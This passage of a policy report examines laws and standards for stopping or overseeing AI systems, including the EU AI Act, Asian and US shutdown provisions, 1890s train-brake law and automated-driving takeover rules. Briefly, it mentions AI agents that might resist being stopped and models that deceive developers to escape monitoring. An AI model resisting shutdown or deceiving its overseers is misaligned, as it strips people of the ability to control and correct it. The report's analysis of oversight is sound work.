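Articles 13, 14 and 26 are law but do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems a few days before the Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Annex III areas, such as the admissions software, and from 2 August 2028 to systems under the product laws in Annex I, such as the pump. Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models, prohibited practices and transparency still began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

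The lawmakers said they delayed the rules mainly because standards and guidance were late, including the standard on human oversight that European bodies are drafting, and because member states were slow to set up their national authorities. The amendments left the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 26 unchanged but weakened a more general duty on training. Companies now have to support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must still be competent.

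Many systems will be exempt for longer, because a system already on the market when the duties start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model rather than the individual unit. If a company lawfully sells one pump of a new model in July 2028, it can keep selling identical pumps for years without meeting Article 14, although the rules on medical devices still apply. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

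Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the sector's own law governs, in this case the machinery regulation. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation. These must reflect the requirements in the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028.

### Emergency shutdown and suspension in Asia

South Korea had a law on shutting down AI before the EU did. Under Article 60 of its 2020 Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent "imminent harm to people's lives or bodies" (in the official translation that Perez reprints). Developers, users and service providers must comply unless they have good cause not to.

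A company can fulfil the duty to comply only if someone can shut its system down, but no binding rule requires companies to build systems that allow this. The science minister may only recommend it. A company that never built a shutdown function could therefore argue that it has good cause for refusing. Perez instead objects that the power is spread across the whole central government, with no institution prepared to use it in an emergency.

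Korea's newer AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026, requires providers of "high-impact" AI to assign people to manage and oversee it, but does not mention a shutdown function among their duties. If an investigation finds that a company has broken the rules, the minister can order it to stop or correct the violation, which may mean withdrawing the system until the company has appointed overseers. The Act refers to the older law's emergency shutdown only to fund research into how to implement it, which suggests the legislature did not think engineers had settled how to do this.

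Perez considers Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, the most complete national law on who must stop a system. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly use technical measures to fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can also require a suspension or recall. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help fix it. The law thus requires a stop after something has gone wrong, whereas the overseer under Article 14 should be able to prevent the harm. The exception is for systems that were already running in March 2026, which have twelve months to comply, or eighteen in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the authorities can have them suspended if they risk causing serious harm, even without an incident.

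Chinese rules mostly concern information. Under measures in force since August 2023, a provider of generative AI that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it. Regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious. A provider can comply by blocking certain outputs while the model keeps running, so the measures require control over the system's outputs, not a way to halt it. Separate measures on human-like services, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026. They require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit functions or stop the service, and to store the relevant records. Perez found no other law in force that specifies what to preserve when a system stops.

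### Proposals in the United States

No law in the United States gives anyone the power to halt a running AI system, though California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, including when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

The federal government nonetheless used export controls to bring about a stop in June 2026. It ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, then restored access in stages until 1 July. In the terms of TS 8200, the company had a control point for shutting off all users but none for shutting off only foreign nationals. A government can stop part of a service without stopping the rest only if the company has built controls that separate the two.

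In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of a model's training, the model itself and every derivative under their control. The shutdown requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would use the shutdown, and to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

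Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress on 23 July 2026. It would require developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. After an incident defined in the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures, and the developer would have to preserve the model and its operating data. The bill had one co-sponsor, and the House had referred it to a subcommittee, but it had not become law by early October.

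| Law or bill | Status | Who can stop or order a stop | When | Must someone build in the means to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | The assigned overseer | When the overseer judges it necessary | Yes, as appropriate and proportionate |
| Korea, Article 60 | In force | Any central agency, by request | Imminent harm to life or body | No, only recommended |
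| Korea, AI Framework Act | In force | The science minister | After a finding of violation | Not expressly |
| Vietnam, AI law | In force | Developers, providers and state agencies | After a serious incident | Not expressly |
| China, 2023 and 2026 measures | In force | Providers and regulators | Illegal content, security threats or violations | Not expressly |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | The developer | Conditions set in advance by the developer | Yes |
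| AI Kill Switch Act | Before a House subcommittee | The Secretary of Homeland Security | After a defined incident | Yes |

### A survey of forty instruments

Perez surveyed forty instruments to compare these provisions in the October 2026 version of his article. He included national, regional and international instruments written mainly to govern AI, and the technical standards and company policies that operate alongside them. He left out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that ban a particular output, such as deepfakes. He also did not count measures against a single user, since the system keeps running for everyone else. He acknowledges that the list does not cover every jurisdiction and is probably incomplete even by his own criterion.

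Seven of the forty instruments contain a binding stop requirement. Perez counted three kinds of requirement: a public authority's power to order a halt, a private party's duty to carry one out, and a duty to build the ability to stop into the system. The seven are the EU AI Act, the two Korean acts, Vietnam's law, the two Chinese measures and California's AI Transparency Act. The Californian law qualifies only because of a rule on licensees who modify a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. The provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system.

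The proportion of seven in forty understates how common binding stop requirements are in law. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which Perez counts separately although they address the same problem in similar ways. Another twelve are standards, company policies and international or voluntary commitments, which generally do not bind anyone by themselves. If those twelve are excluded and the chatbot laws are counted as one, seven of sixteen instruments have a binding stop requirement. The count also excludes vehicle codes, which in Texas, for example, require the authorities to suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict the authorisation of an automated vehicle that is not in a safe condition to operate.

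Perez's narrower finding does not depend on how he counted. Only three of the seven instruments provide for stopping the running system itself: the EU AI Act, Korea's Article 60 and Vietnam's law. The other four provide for stopping a service, a flow of information or a licensee's use. Of the first three, only the EU AI Act requires the system to be built with a means of stopping it.

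## Must controllability be settled before regulators write oversight rules?

The EU made a means of stopping compulsory for high-risk AI before any European standard explained how to build one. South Korea wrote "emergency shutdown" into law in 2020 and later had to fund research into how it might work. An engineer could object that both legislatures worked in the wrong order, since TS 8200 calls controllability a "technical prerequisite" of human oversight. The objection runs as follows:

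1. An oversight rule requires a person to be able to do certain things, such as stop a system.
2. A person can do these things only if the system allows it.
3. A rule that nobody can meet or check does not protect anyone.
4. Regulators therefore need to know what controllability is available before they fix the requirement.

This goes further than TS 8200. ISO/IEC offer the specification mainly as guidance on designing and using AI systems, and its introduction gives legislatures no advice on timing.

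### Do the premises hold?

Article 14 of the AI Act fits the first premise, since it lists what the overseer must be able to do. Other rules require only that oversight be arranged. Korea's AI Framework Act, for example, requires providers of high-impact AI to assign people to oversee it, which a company can do however little control its system allows. Regulators can write such a rule without knowing anything about the technology, but it does little to help the person assigned if the system has no stop function.

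The second premise is true of stopping a pump but not of ignoring a ranked list of job applicants. Whether it is true also depends on what counts as the system, since Summer Yue could stop OpenClaw only on the computer that hosted it. A regulator therefore has to ask about the whole installation, including the AI software, power supply and network access.

An oversight rule that nobody can meet amounts to a ban. A provider must satisfy Article 14 before selling a high-risk system, so if no company can build a fully automatic drug pump that can be stopped in time, no company may sell one. The rule then protects patients by keeping the pump out of hospitals, but they also lose any benefit it would have brought. This is a problem mainly if the legislature did not intend a ban.

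A rule that people can meet but nobody can check is worse. A careful company spends money on complying, but neither the hospital nor the authority can tell it apart from a careless company that only claims to comply. A court may still be able to apply the rule after an accident, when it can examine one machine and one patient and question expert witnesses.

The conclusion is therefore too strong. Regulators should find out whether a control is available, because this determines whether their rule will make products safer or remove them from the market. They can learn this from existing machines, tests and accident reports, without a finished specification. They do need some method of checking by the time they start enforcing the rule.

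The obstacle is also sometimes unclear authority rather than missing technology. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories independently classify some 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, under a protocol fixed in advance. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was conceivable but did not happen, the reason varied with the type of harm. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, someone usually had a practical way to intervene but nobody had clear authority to use it. With vehicles, robots and AI agents, the technical capacity was mostly missing. These are language models' judgements about what might have happened, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact percentage. If the pattern is right, settling controllability first would help with robots but would not close the main legal gap for fraud and deepfakes.

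### Three meanings of "prerequisite"

Oversight logically requires control when it means intervening in a running system. But this requirement applies to the product when it is used, so it doesn't matter whether parliament or the standards committee finishes its text first.

In practice, an oversight rule cannot be checked without a specification. An inspector deciding whether people can "effectively" oversee a drug pump needs to know how many seconds a stop may take, what state the pump must end up in, and how to test this. The answers could come from a standard, the authority, or a time budget that the manufacturer has calculated and documented. TS 8200 cannot provide them alone, because it covers AI in every sector and the acceptable stopping time depends on the drug.

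On the chronological reading, the specification must exist before the law. Only this reading supports the complaint about the order in which the EU worked, and it can be checked against the record.

### What the dates show

The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021, according to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024). The project record for TS 8200 begins on 11 August 2021, and ISO/IEC published the specification on 10 April 2024.

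| Date | Legislation | Specifications and standards |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | South Korea adopts its emergency shutdown clause | |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act | |
| August 2021 | | Work on TS 8200 starts |
| 2023 | The Commission requests European standards; in December, the EU institutions agree on the Act | TS 8200 reaches the draft stage in October |
| April 2024 | | ISO and IEC publish TS 8200 |
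| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the duties for high-risk systems | The European draft on human oversight goes to public enquiry |
| December 2027 and August 2028 | The duties start to apply | |

The European draft developed slowly. In the catalogue of Serbia's standards body, ISS, human oversight first appears as one topic in a broader document that also covered logging and transparency. Comments on that document closed in November 2024, and ISS (2026) registered a separate part for human oversight in March 2026. BSI published the British edition, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 30 July, more than five years after the Commission's proposal. DIN published the German edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August, with comments open until 7 October.

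Regulators can write an oversight rule before a controllability specification exists, as the Commission did when it proposed its rule four months before work on TS 8200 started. But the argument that legislatures should wait for a specification is harder to dismiss, because late standards were one of the main reasons the EU had to postpone the duties.

But waiting for the standards before writing the Act might have delayed both. The European bodies are writing their standard on human oversight because the Commission asked for standards to support the Act, and it would have had little reason to ask without a bill. TS 8200 shows that specifications can also arise independently, since its stated purpose does not mention the Act. Yet its publication did not meet the need for a standard on human oversight, and the European bodies were still drafting theirs more than two years later.

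The postponement amounts to a compromise. The legislature writes the duty first, and companies have to meet it only after they have had time to use a standard. This fits the practical reading of "prerequisite" but not the chronological one. The compromise works only if the standard is available before December 2027. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reported that the responsible committee had adopted a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments, although the dates could still change.

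### Goals in the law, methods in the standards

Defenders of the EU's approach can reply that the order was deliberate. As Gornet and Maxwell explain, European product laws set "essential requirements" and leave manufacturers some freedom in how to meet them. European standards organisations then write harmonised standards that describe one way to do so. If a company follows such a standard, its product is presumed to conform to the law. A company can use another method if it can prove that the result is as good as the law demands.

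This arrangement has clear advantages for AI because engineers know more than legislators about stop functions, and a committee can revise a standard more easily than a parliament can amend an act. If the EU had listed acceptable control points in 2021, it might have described switches on machines and overlooked programs that delete email.

Until the standards are ready, however, companies have a duty but no agreed way to tell whether they have met it. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, note that the Act leaves each provider to judge what level of human oversight is "effective" for its product. They warn that immature standards could make compliance expensive and enforcement inconsistent. One authority might accept the pump that takes 25 seconds to reach a safe state while another rejects it, and both could cite the same article. Large companies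 can pay lawyers to handle this uncertainty, but Pouget and Zuhdi recall that unclear wording in the EU's data protection regulation placed a disproportionate burden on small and medium-sized firms.

The Commission has written exact specifications in other fields. For tests that diagnose HIV or the virus that causes COVID-19, it sets the number of experiments, whether laypeople or experts carry them out, what they record and which thresholds a test must pass. By comparison, when the Commission's research centre assessed eight promising AI standards, it rated the maturity and detail of all of them as middling or poor.

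Following a harmonised standard is voluntary in theory, but Gornet and Maxwell describe any other route as difficult if not impossible in practice. Some providers of high-risk systems can also avoid an assessment by an outside body if they apply harmonised standards. If the standards don't exist, these providers cannot use that easier procedure.

Some of the standards needed to judge human oversight may never be written. The Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and according to Pouget and Zuhdi, the people writing the standards feel they have neither the expertise nor the authority to set thresholds for acceptable risks to rights. Gornet and Maxwell argue that no technical standard can certify compliance with fundamental rights, because a violation depends on its context and a court has to decide it. Although a committee can agree on how quickly a drug pump must stop,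 it cannot settle in advance when software that scores university applicants has treated one of them unfairly. A legislature that waited for a complete specification of oversight would therefore never write rules for the areas where rights matter most.

### Train brakes and the law of 1893

A stronger case for legislating early comes from technology-forcing laws, which require a result that an industry does not yet achieve and set a date for it. One example is the Safety Appliance Act, which the U.S. Congress passed in March 1893. At the time, brakemen slowed freight trains by working hand brakes from the tops of moving cars, and many fell off or struck bridges. The Act required every interstate train, from 1 January 1898, to have enough cars with power brakes for the engineer to "control its speed without requiring brakemen to use the common hand brake".

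Like the AI Act, this law required a result rather than a specific product. But the result was much easier to check than "effective" oversight, because anyone could see whether brakemen were still working the hand brakes. Each violation carried a penalty of $100. Courts had usually denied injured workers compensation if the employer could show that they had accepted the risk, and the law removed this defence for injuries caused by equipment that did not comply with the new rules.

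George Westinghouse developed the air brake without a mandate from Congress. He patented his first version in 1869, and by 1880 American railroads had fitted the automatic version to 2,211 locomotives and 7,224 cars, according to Linda Hall Library's *The Transcontinental Railroad*. The automatic version used compressed air to hold the brakes off, so a train that broke in two lost its air and braked by itself. By 1889, about 92% of passenger cars had automatic air brakes, but fewer than 8% of freight cars did, according to figures in Usselman (1984), *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*.

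The difference was partly technical. When the engineer released air at the front of a long freight train, the pressure at the rear dropped much later, so the front cars braked while the rear ones were still pushing. A committee of the railroads' car builders studied the problem in the Burlington trials of 1886 and 1887. Westinghouse then enlarged the air pipe and altered the valve on each car, so that an emergency signal reached the last car almost immediately. A workable brake for long freight trains therefore existed about six years before the Act. Some railroads adopted air brakes widely before the Act. The Northern Pacific had them on 75% to 80% of its freight cars by 1891, according to notes published by Stanford University.

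The remaining obstacle was coordination. Freight cars travelled over the lines of many companies, so a railroad that paid for brakes on its own cars still had to haul other companies' cars that lacked them. Usselman found that most railroads equipped their freight trains only after the industry had developed ways to act together. The Act helped by setting a common deadline and by letting a railroad that had equipped its own cars refuse cars without compatible brakes.

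Congress used a procedure similar to the European one. It gave an industry body, the American Railway Association, ninety days to propose a standard height for drawbars, the bars that couple freight cars, and told the Interstate Commerce Commission to choose one if the association failed. McDonald (1993), in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, dates the Commission's order adopting the association's standard to 6 June 1893, about three months after the Act. The European bodies have had more than three years since the European Commission's request, but drawbar height is far simpler to standardize than human oversight.

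The brake rule took longer. Railroads had opposed safety legislation because of its cost, and many asked for more time because a depression had left them short of money. The Commission granted extensions, which delayed full implementation until August 1900. In 1903, a decade after the law passed, Congress replaced its vague demand for "a sufficient number" of braked cars with a minimum of 50%. The Commission raised the minimum to 75% in 1905 and 85% in 1910.

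The death rate fell, but not only because of the Act. According to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, the rate at which trainmen died in falls from cars or by striking overhead obstructions declined from 3.25 per thousand around 1889 to 2.44 in 1895 and 2.03 in 1901. Two-thirds of that decline had happened by 1895, three years before the deadline. Some railroads may have been preparing for the deadline, but Aldrich notes that they had begun installing the new equipment after 1888 because it also promised higher productivity.

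The air brake example supports early legislation when a control exists and companies are slow to adopt it. A stop function on a drug pump is like the freight brake after 1887, and a legislature can require it before a committee has agreed on the details. If nobody yet knows how to intervene in a system in time, an oversight rule is like a hypothetical 1870 law requiring air brakes on long freight trains. Railroads would have had to stop running those trains or break the law, and Westinghouse would not have known how to redesign the valve, whatever the deadline.

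### What regulators can do when control is not possible

Perez observes that physics determines how long a train needs to stop, and no rule can shorten this time. A regulator can still limit the train's speed, or set a minimum distance between trains, so that the available brakes are good enough. The cap on the drug pump's flow works the same way. Limits suit systems that remain useful when slower or less powerful. For AI agents that might resist being stopped, Perez similarly recommends restricting in advance what they can reach and adding outside safeguards that don't depend on their cooperation.

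Requiring human approval before a system acts can replace the ability to stop it, if the system can wait. For example, the EU requires two people to confirm a face recognition match before it is acted on. Prior approval is useless for emergency braking, and it provides little oversight when people face so many requests that they approve all of them.

A regulator can also require approval of a whole product before its release. Nobody has to react within seconds, but safety depends on how well the tests predicted the product's behaviour. The United States has so far declined to require this for AI models. Perez cites a June 2026 executive order, which states that its section on advanced models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

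Review afterwards is acceptable where people can undo the harm or compensate for it. A bank can reconsider a refused loan, and a reviewer who finds a pattern of wrong refusals can have the software corrected before it handles more applications. Nobody can reverse a fatal overdose. According to the table of contents published by DIN, the European draft standard has a clause headed "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" and another on retrospective review. Its drafters evidently expect some systems to run too fast for a person to step in. A provider that relied on review alone would still have to explain why a stop function was not "appropriate and proportionate" under Article 14.

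If the harm is grave and irreversible and no limit makes the system safe enough, the only option left to regulators is to forbid its use. Standards can also discourage a use. Pouget and Zuhdi note that IEC 61508-3, a software safety standard, recommends against AI in safety-critical systems because engineers cannot verify its parts the way they verify ordinary code.

A ban needs evidence that applies to all the systems it covers. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then issued a second order with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

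Aviation regulators have made bans more precise by stating what would end them. In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software had interacted dangerously with a sensor and the pilots. The agency acted within days of the second crash, before investigators had established a cause, and allowed only aircraft already in the air to finish their flights. It set no date for the aircraft's return. In November 2020 it lifted the ban and listed the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again. Perez finds no comparable sequence in AI governance. A conditional ban also forces the manufacturer to develop safer technology, since it can regain its market only by making the product safe.

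## How did regulators of automated driving put controllability into rules?

The rules for cars are more exact than Article 14 of the AI Act, which does not specify how quickly a person must be able to stop a system. ISO 26262, the voluntary safety standard for road vehicles, grades dangerous faults by the share of people who could avoid harm. UN Regulation No. 157, which binds the countries that apply it, specifies the timing, in seconds, with which a self-driving car must hand control back to its driver.

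### How ISO 26262 grades controllability

In ISO 26262, controllability describes a dangerous situation rather than a product. The same steering fault may be easy to correct on an empty road but impossible on a narrow bridge. The standard has four classes of controllability, and a higher number means less control.

| Class | Description | Drivers or other road users who can usually avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
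| C0 | Controllable in general | No figure |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

The standard requires more careful engineering where people are less able to prevent harm, but it does not forbid faults in class C3. Engineers combine controllability with severity, from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal ones), and with exposure, from E1 (very unlikely driving situations) to E4 (common ones). The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D, the most. The standard gives the levels in a table, but adding the three class numbers produces the same result: 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. At 6 or below, ordinary quality management is enough.

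Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, applied this method for the US road safety agency. In one case, the system steers too little at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway, and the car leaves the road and hits a solid obstacle. The crash could kill someone (S3), and cars spend more than 10% of their operating time driving in such conditions (E4). The driver should be watching the road, but the analysts assumed that some drivers would not be, so they chose C3. These ratings add up to 10, which gives ASIL D. If at least 90% of drivers could steer back in time, the controllability class would be C2 and the level would fall to ASIL C.

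The choice of class therefore depends on how fast an inattentive driver reacts, and the studies that Becker and colleagues consulted differ widely on this. In one study of lane departure warnings, disengaged drivers took about 0.7 seconds to start steering after an alert. Other studies suggested that drivers need around 10 seconds to refocus on the road. At 130 km/h, a car travels 25 metres in 0.7 seconds and 361 metres in 10 seconds.

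*Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), a paper from the motor maker Protean Electric, calls controllability the critical factor in setting the safety integrity level, but finds it unclear how engineers should build the evidence for the controllability class they choose. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* adds that engineers have to make many assumptions even with the standard's examples. Experiments can replace some of these assumptions, but they need many people. Even if every test driver avoids the crash, a car maker needs 29 of them to show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of all drivers would, and 299 for 99% of drivers.

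### Ten seconds to take over

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without the driver's input. These systems are Level 3 on the driving automation scale of the engineering body SAE, which means the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. At Level 2 the driver must keep watching the road, and at Levels 4 and 5 the car does not rely on a driver to take over. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023. Drivers can use the system only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

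The car must first check that the driver can take over. It checks that the driver is in the seat and wearing a seat belt, and looks for at least two signs of availability from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it finds fewer than two, it warns the driver. If the warning lasts 15 seconds, the car must prompt the driver to take over.

The regulation calls this request a "transition demand". The car must issue one as soon as it detects a failure or an unexpected obstacle such as roadworks. Before a planned event, such as leaving the motorway, it must ask early enough to come to a stop first if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, the sequence for an unresponsive driver looks like this:

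| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a signal, adds a sound or vibration, suspends films and similar activities on its screens, and keeps driving | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include vibration or another signal the driver can feel | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Switches on its hazard lights and starts to stop by itself | 361 m |
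| About 19 s | Comes to a standstill | 524 m |

The distances assume that the car holds its speed for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4.0 m/s², the maximum it should aim for under the regulation. Such a car would have to ask the driver to take over at least 524 metres before its exit. After a severe failure, it may begin stopping immediately.

The automatic stop is called a "minimum risk manoeuvre", and it must end in the least dangerous place the car can reach. A system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there, for instance onto the hard shoulder. Otherwise the car stops in its own lane. It cannot move off again without manual input, and the driver has to restart the engine before using the system again.

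The driver can override the system by steering, or by braking harder than it does. Taking hold of the wheel during a transition demand also ends the automated driving, but only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. This check guards against handing control to someone who has grabbed the wheel without knowing what is happening.

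According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system "at any time", but later paragraphs make exceptions. The car is allowed to weaken or suppress an input that it expects to cause an imminent collision, and to delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre. These exceptions protect a startled driver who jerks the wheel towards another car. But if the car's sensors are wrong about the danger, the driver may be unable to take over when it is most necessary.

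The regulation does not rely on the driver in emergencies. If another car cuts in, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to impact is longer than

speed difference ÷ 12 + 0.35

with the speed difference in metres per second and the result in seconds. The formula allows 0.35 seconds before the car brakes at 6 m/s². If the other car is 10 m/s (36 km/h) slower, the limit is about 1.2 seconds. The duty applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and it keeps a steady speed.

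### How long do drivers need?

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on takeovers, summarises an analysis of 520 takeover cases from earlier studies. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. Four vehicle manufacturers reported another 1,143 takeovers, which took 1.14 seconds on average. The 10 seconds in the UN regulation is almost four times the average in the earlier studies, but about half the longest mean.

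An average is also a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who determine whether a situation belongs in C2 or C3. Takeover times vary partly because researchers measure different things. Under ISO 21959, takeover time ends when manual driving starts, while in the review it ends at the driver's first conscious input. Some of the studies in the review found that the time drivers take to get their hands and feet ready hardly varies between situations, so the differences probably come mainly from how long drivers need to understand what is going on.

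Experiments have tested a wide range of warning times. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), 37 people in a driving simulator had 4, 8 or 12 seconds' notice while busy with visual tasks, and could take over at any point in a countdown by pressing a button on the wheel. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes an experiment at Delft University of Technology that combined three traffic densities with three side tasks. Each participant made nine takeovers, and each request came 7 seconds before a collision ahead. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, some drivers were allowed to sleep in a reclined seat and had 30 seconds to take over.

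Ten seconds is a reasonable allowance for a driver who is awake, but may be far too short for one who is asleep. The UN regulation therefore requires the system to check that the driver is available, but it can take up to 30 seconds to detect that a driver has fallen asleep. Warnings follow for 15 seconds, then a transition demand for at least 10. In total, the car may drive for 55 seconds, or about 2 kilometres at 130 km/h, before it begins to stop. This is acceptable only because the system keeps driving competently during that time.

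*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites research showing that a fast takeover is not necessarily a safe one, because mental load and understanding of the situation also affect how well people drive afterwards. Researchers therefore also measure steering, braking and the remaining time to a collision. The paper adds that drivers of Level 2 cars often take over without being asked to, so there is no obvious moment from which to measure takeover time.

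*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real cars that drifted out of their lane when their systems reached their limits. One issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who relied on the request would almost certainly have reacted too late.

### When nobody is in the driver's seat

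Cars without a driver have no takeover time, and some have no steering wheel or pedals. Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on rating such cars, so they assigned C3 to every hazard at Levels 4 and 5. This is cautious, but the rating no longer distinguishes between cars. A robotaxi that can reach the hard shoulder after a computer failure gets the same class as one that loses its steering.

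Shinde and colleagues, three of whom work for the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics, propose measuring the vehicle's own ability to reach safety, which they call "transferability". A vehicle has it if it can switch from its main driving system to a fallback and reach a safe condition before a fault causes harm, without creating new dangers. The time budget is the same as in the drug pump example, but without the nurse's steps. The proposal keeps ISO 26262's method and adds transferability as a supplement to controllability.

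Transferability also has four classes, from T0 (a seamless, fully redundant fallback) to T3 (no working fallback). To claim a class, a developer must state the type of fault, the road conditions, the time available and the number of tests. The claim must use the lower end of the confidence interval, so 29 successes in 29 tests would count as a success rate of about 90% at 95% confidence, not 100%.

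Shinde and colleagues also distinguish what a vehicle is designed to do from what it can do in a particular place. Suppose a truck's design earns it T1 because it can pull over after a sensor failure. On a long bridge without a hard shoulder, it can only stop in its lane, which may reduce it to T2. The developer then has to qualify the T1 claim, test further or keep the truck off such bridges. If the truck drops by two or more classes, the claim is invalid unless the developer changes the design or the conditions in which the truck may drive.

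The proposal sets no pass marks, because the acceptable success rate depends on the vehicle, the scenario and how much risk the people involved will tolerate. It therefore offers a way to collect comparable evidence, but does not yet have a threshold like the 90% in class C2. It also does not measure human control. A robotaxi could earn T0 even if a support agent had no command to stop it, as in the Waymo incident in Arizona. Transferability replaces the driver's reactions as a safety measure but not as a form of oversight.

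### The global regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum voted for the first global rules on vehicles that perform the whole driving task, with or without a driver to fall back on. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), the forum held two votes on identical requirements, one under a 1958 agreement whose parties recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and one under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada but has no mutual recognition. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the version under the 1998 agreement as a non-binding template that each country can choose to put into its own law.

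The binding version is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027.

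The new rules rely much less on fixed figures than Regulation No. 157. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces session reports in which Japan's representative explained that the new rules depend more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict tests with pass marks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The manufacturer must show that its vehicle drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human, and an authority or assessor reviews the argument.

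The role of the person inside the vehicle also changes. Under Regulation No. 157, the driver can override the system with the manual controls. Inside Global Tech's May 2026 description of the draft lists disabling those controls during automated driving as a possible safeguard against misuse. This makes sense in a robotaxi, where a passenger might grab the wheel, but any human control must then be exercised by other means.

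The forum had good reason to change its approach, since no single takeover time suits both a car with a driver and an empty bus. But a safety case is harder to check than a measured time, because two authorities may disagree about whether its argument is convincing, just as they may disagree about whether oversight is "effective" under the AI Act.

### Why driving could have numerical rules

Regulation No. 157 could use precise figures because it began with a narrow task. Keeping a car in its lane on a motorway involves measurable speeds, distances and braking forces, and the regulation excludes pedestrians and cyclists, who would make the task less predictable. Software that scores university applicants has no comparable quantities to measure, and its errors may show only when someone compares hundreds of decisions.

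Driving also has a state that is usually safe, which is being stopped. A stationary car can be dangerous in a motorway lane, but it is usually safer than a moving car that nobody is driving, and regulators can rank the places where it might stop. A drug pump has no general safe state like this, because stopping the flow may harm the patient. For an AI agent that has sent half of a batch of emails, it is unclear what would even count as a safe state.

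Researchers can measure how quickly hundreds of people in driving simulators respond to the same warning. Nobody has a similar measurement of how long an admissions officer needs to notice that a score is unfair, and the time would depend on the evidence in the file. A drug pump is closer to driving, since a hospital can time how long nurses take to reach the bed and press "hold".

Other regulators can still follow Regulation No. 157 in specifying what the machine must do if the person does not respond, even if they don't use its figures. Similarly, a university could require its software to hold every rejection until an officer has reviewed it, however long that takes.

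## What are the standards bodies writing?

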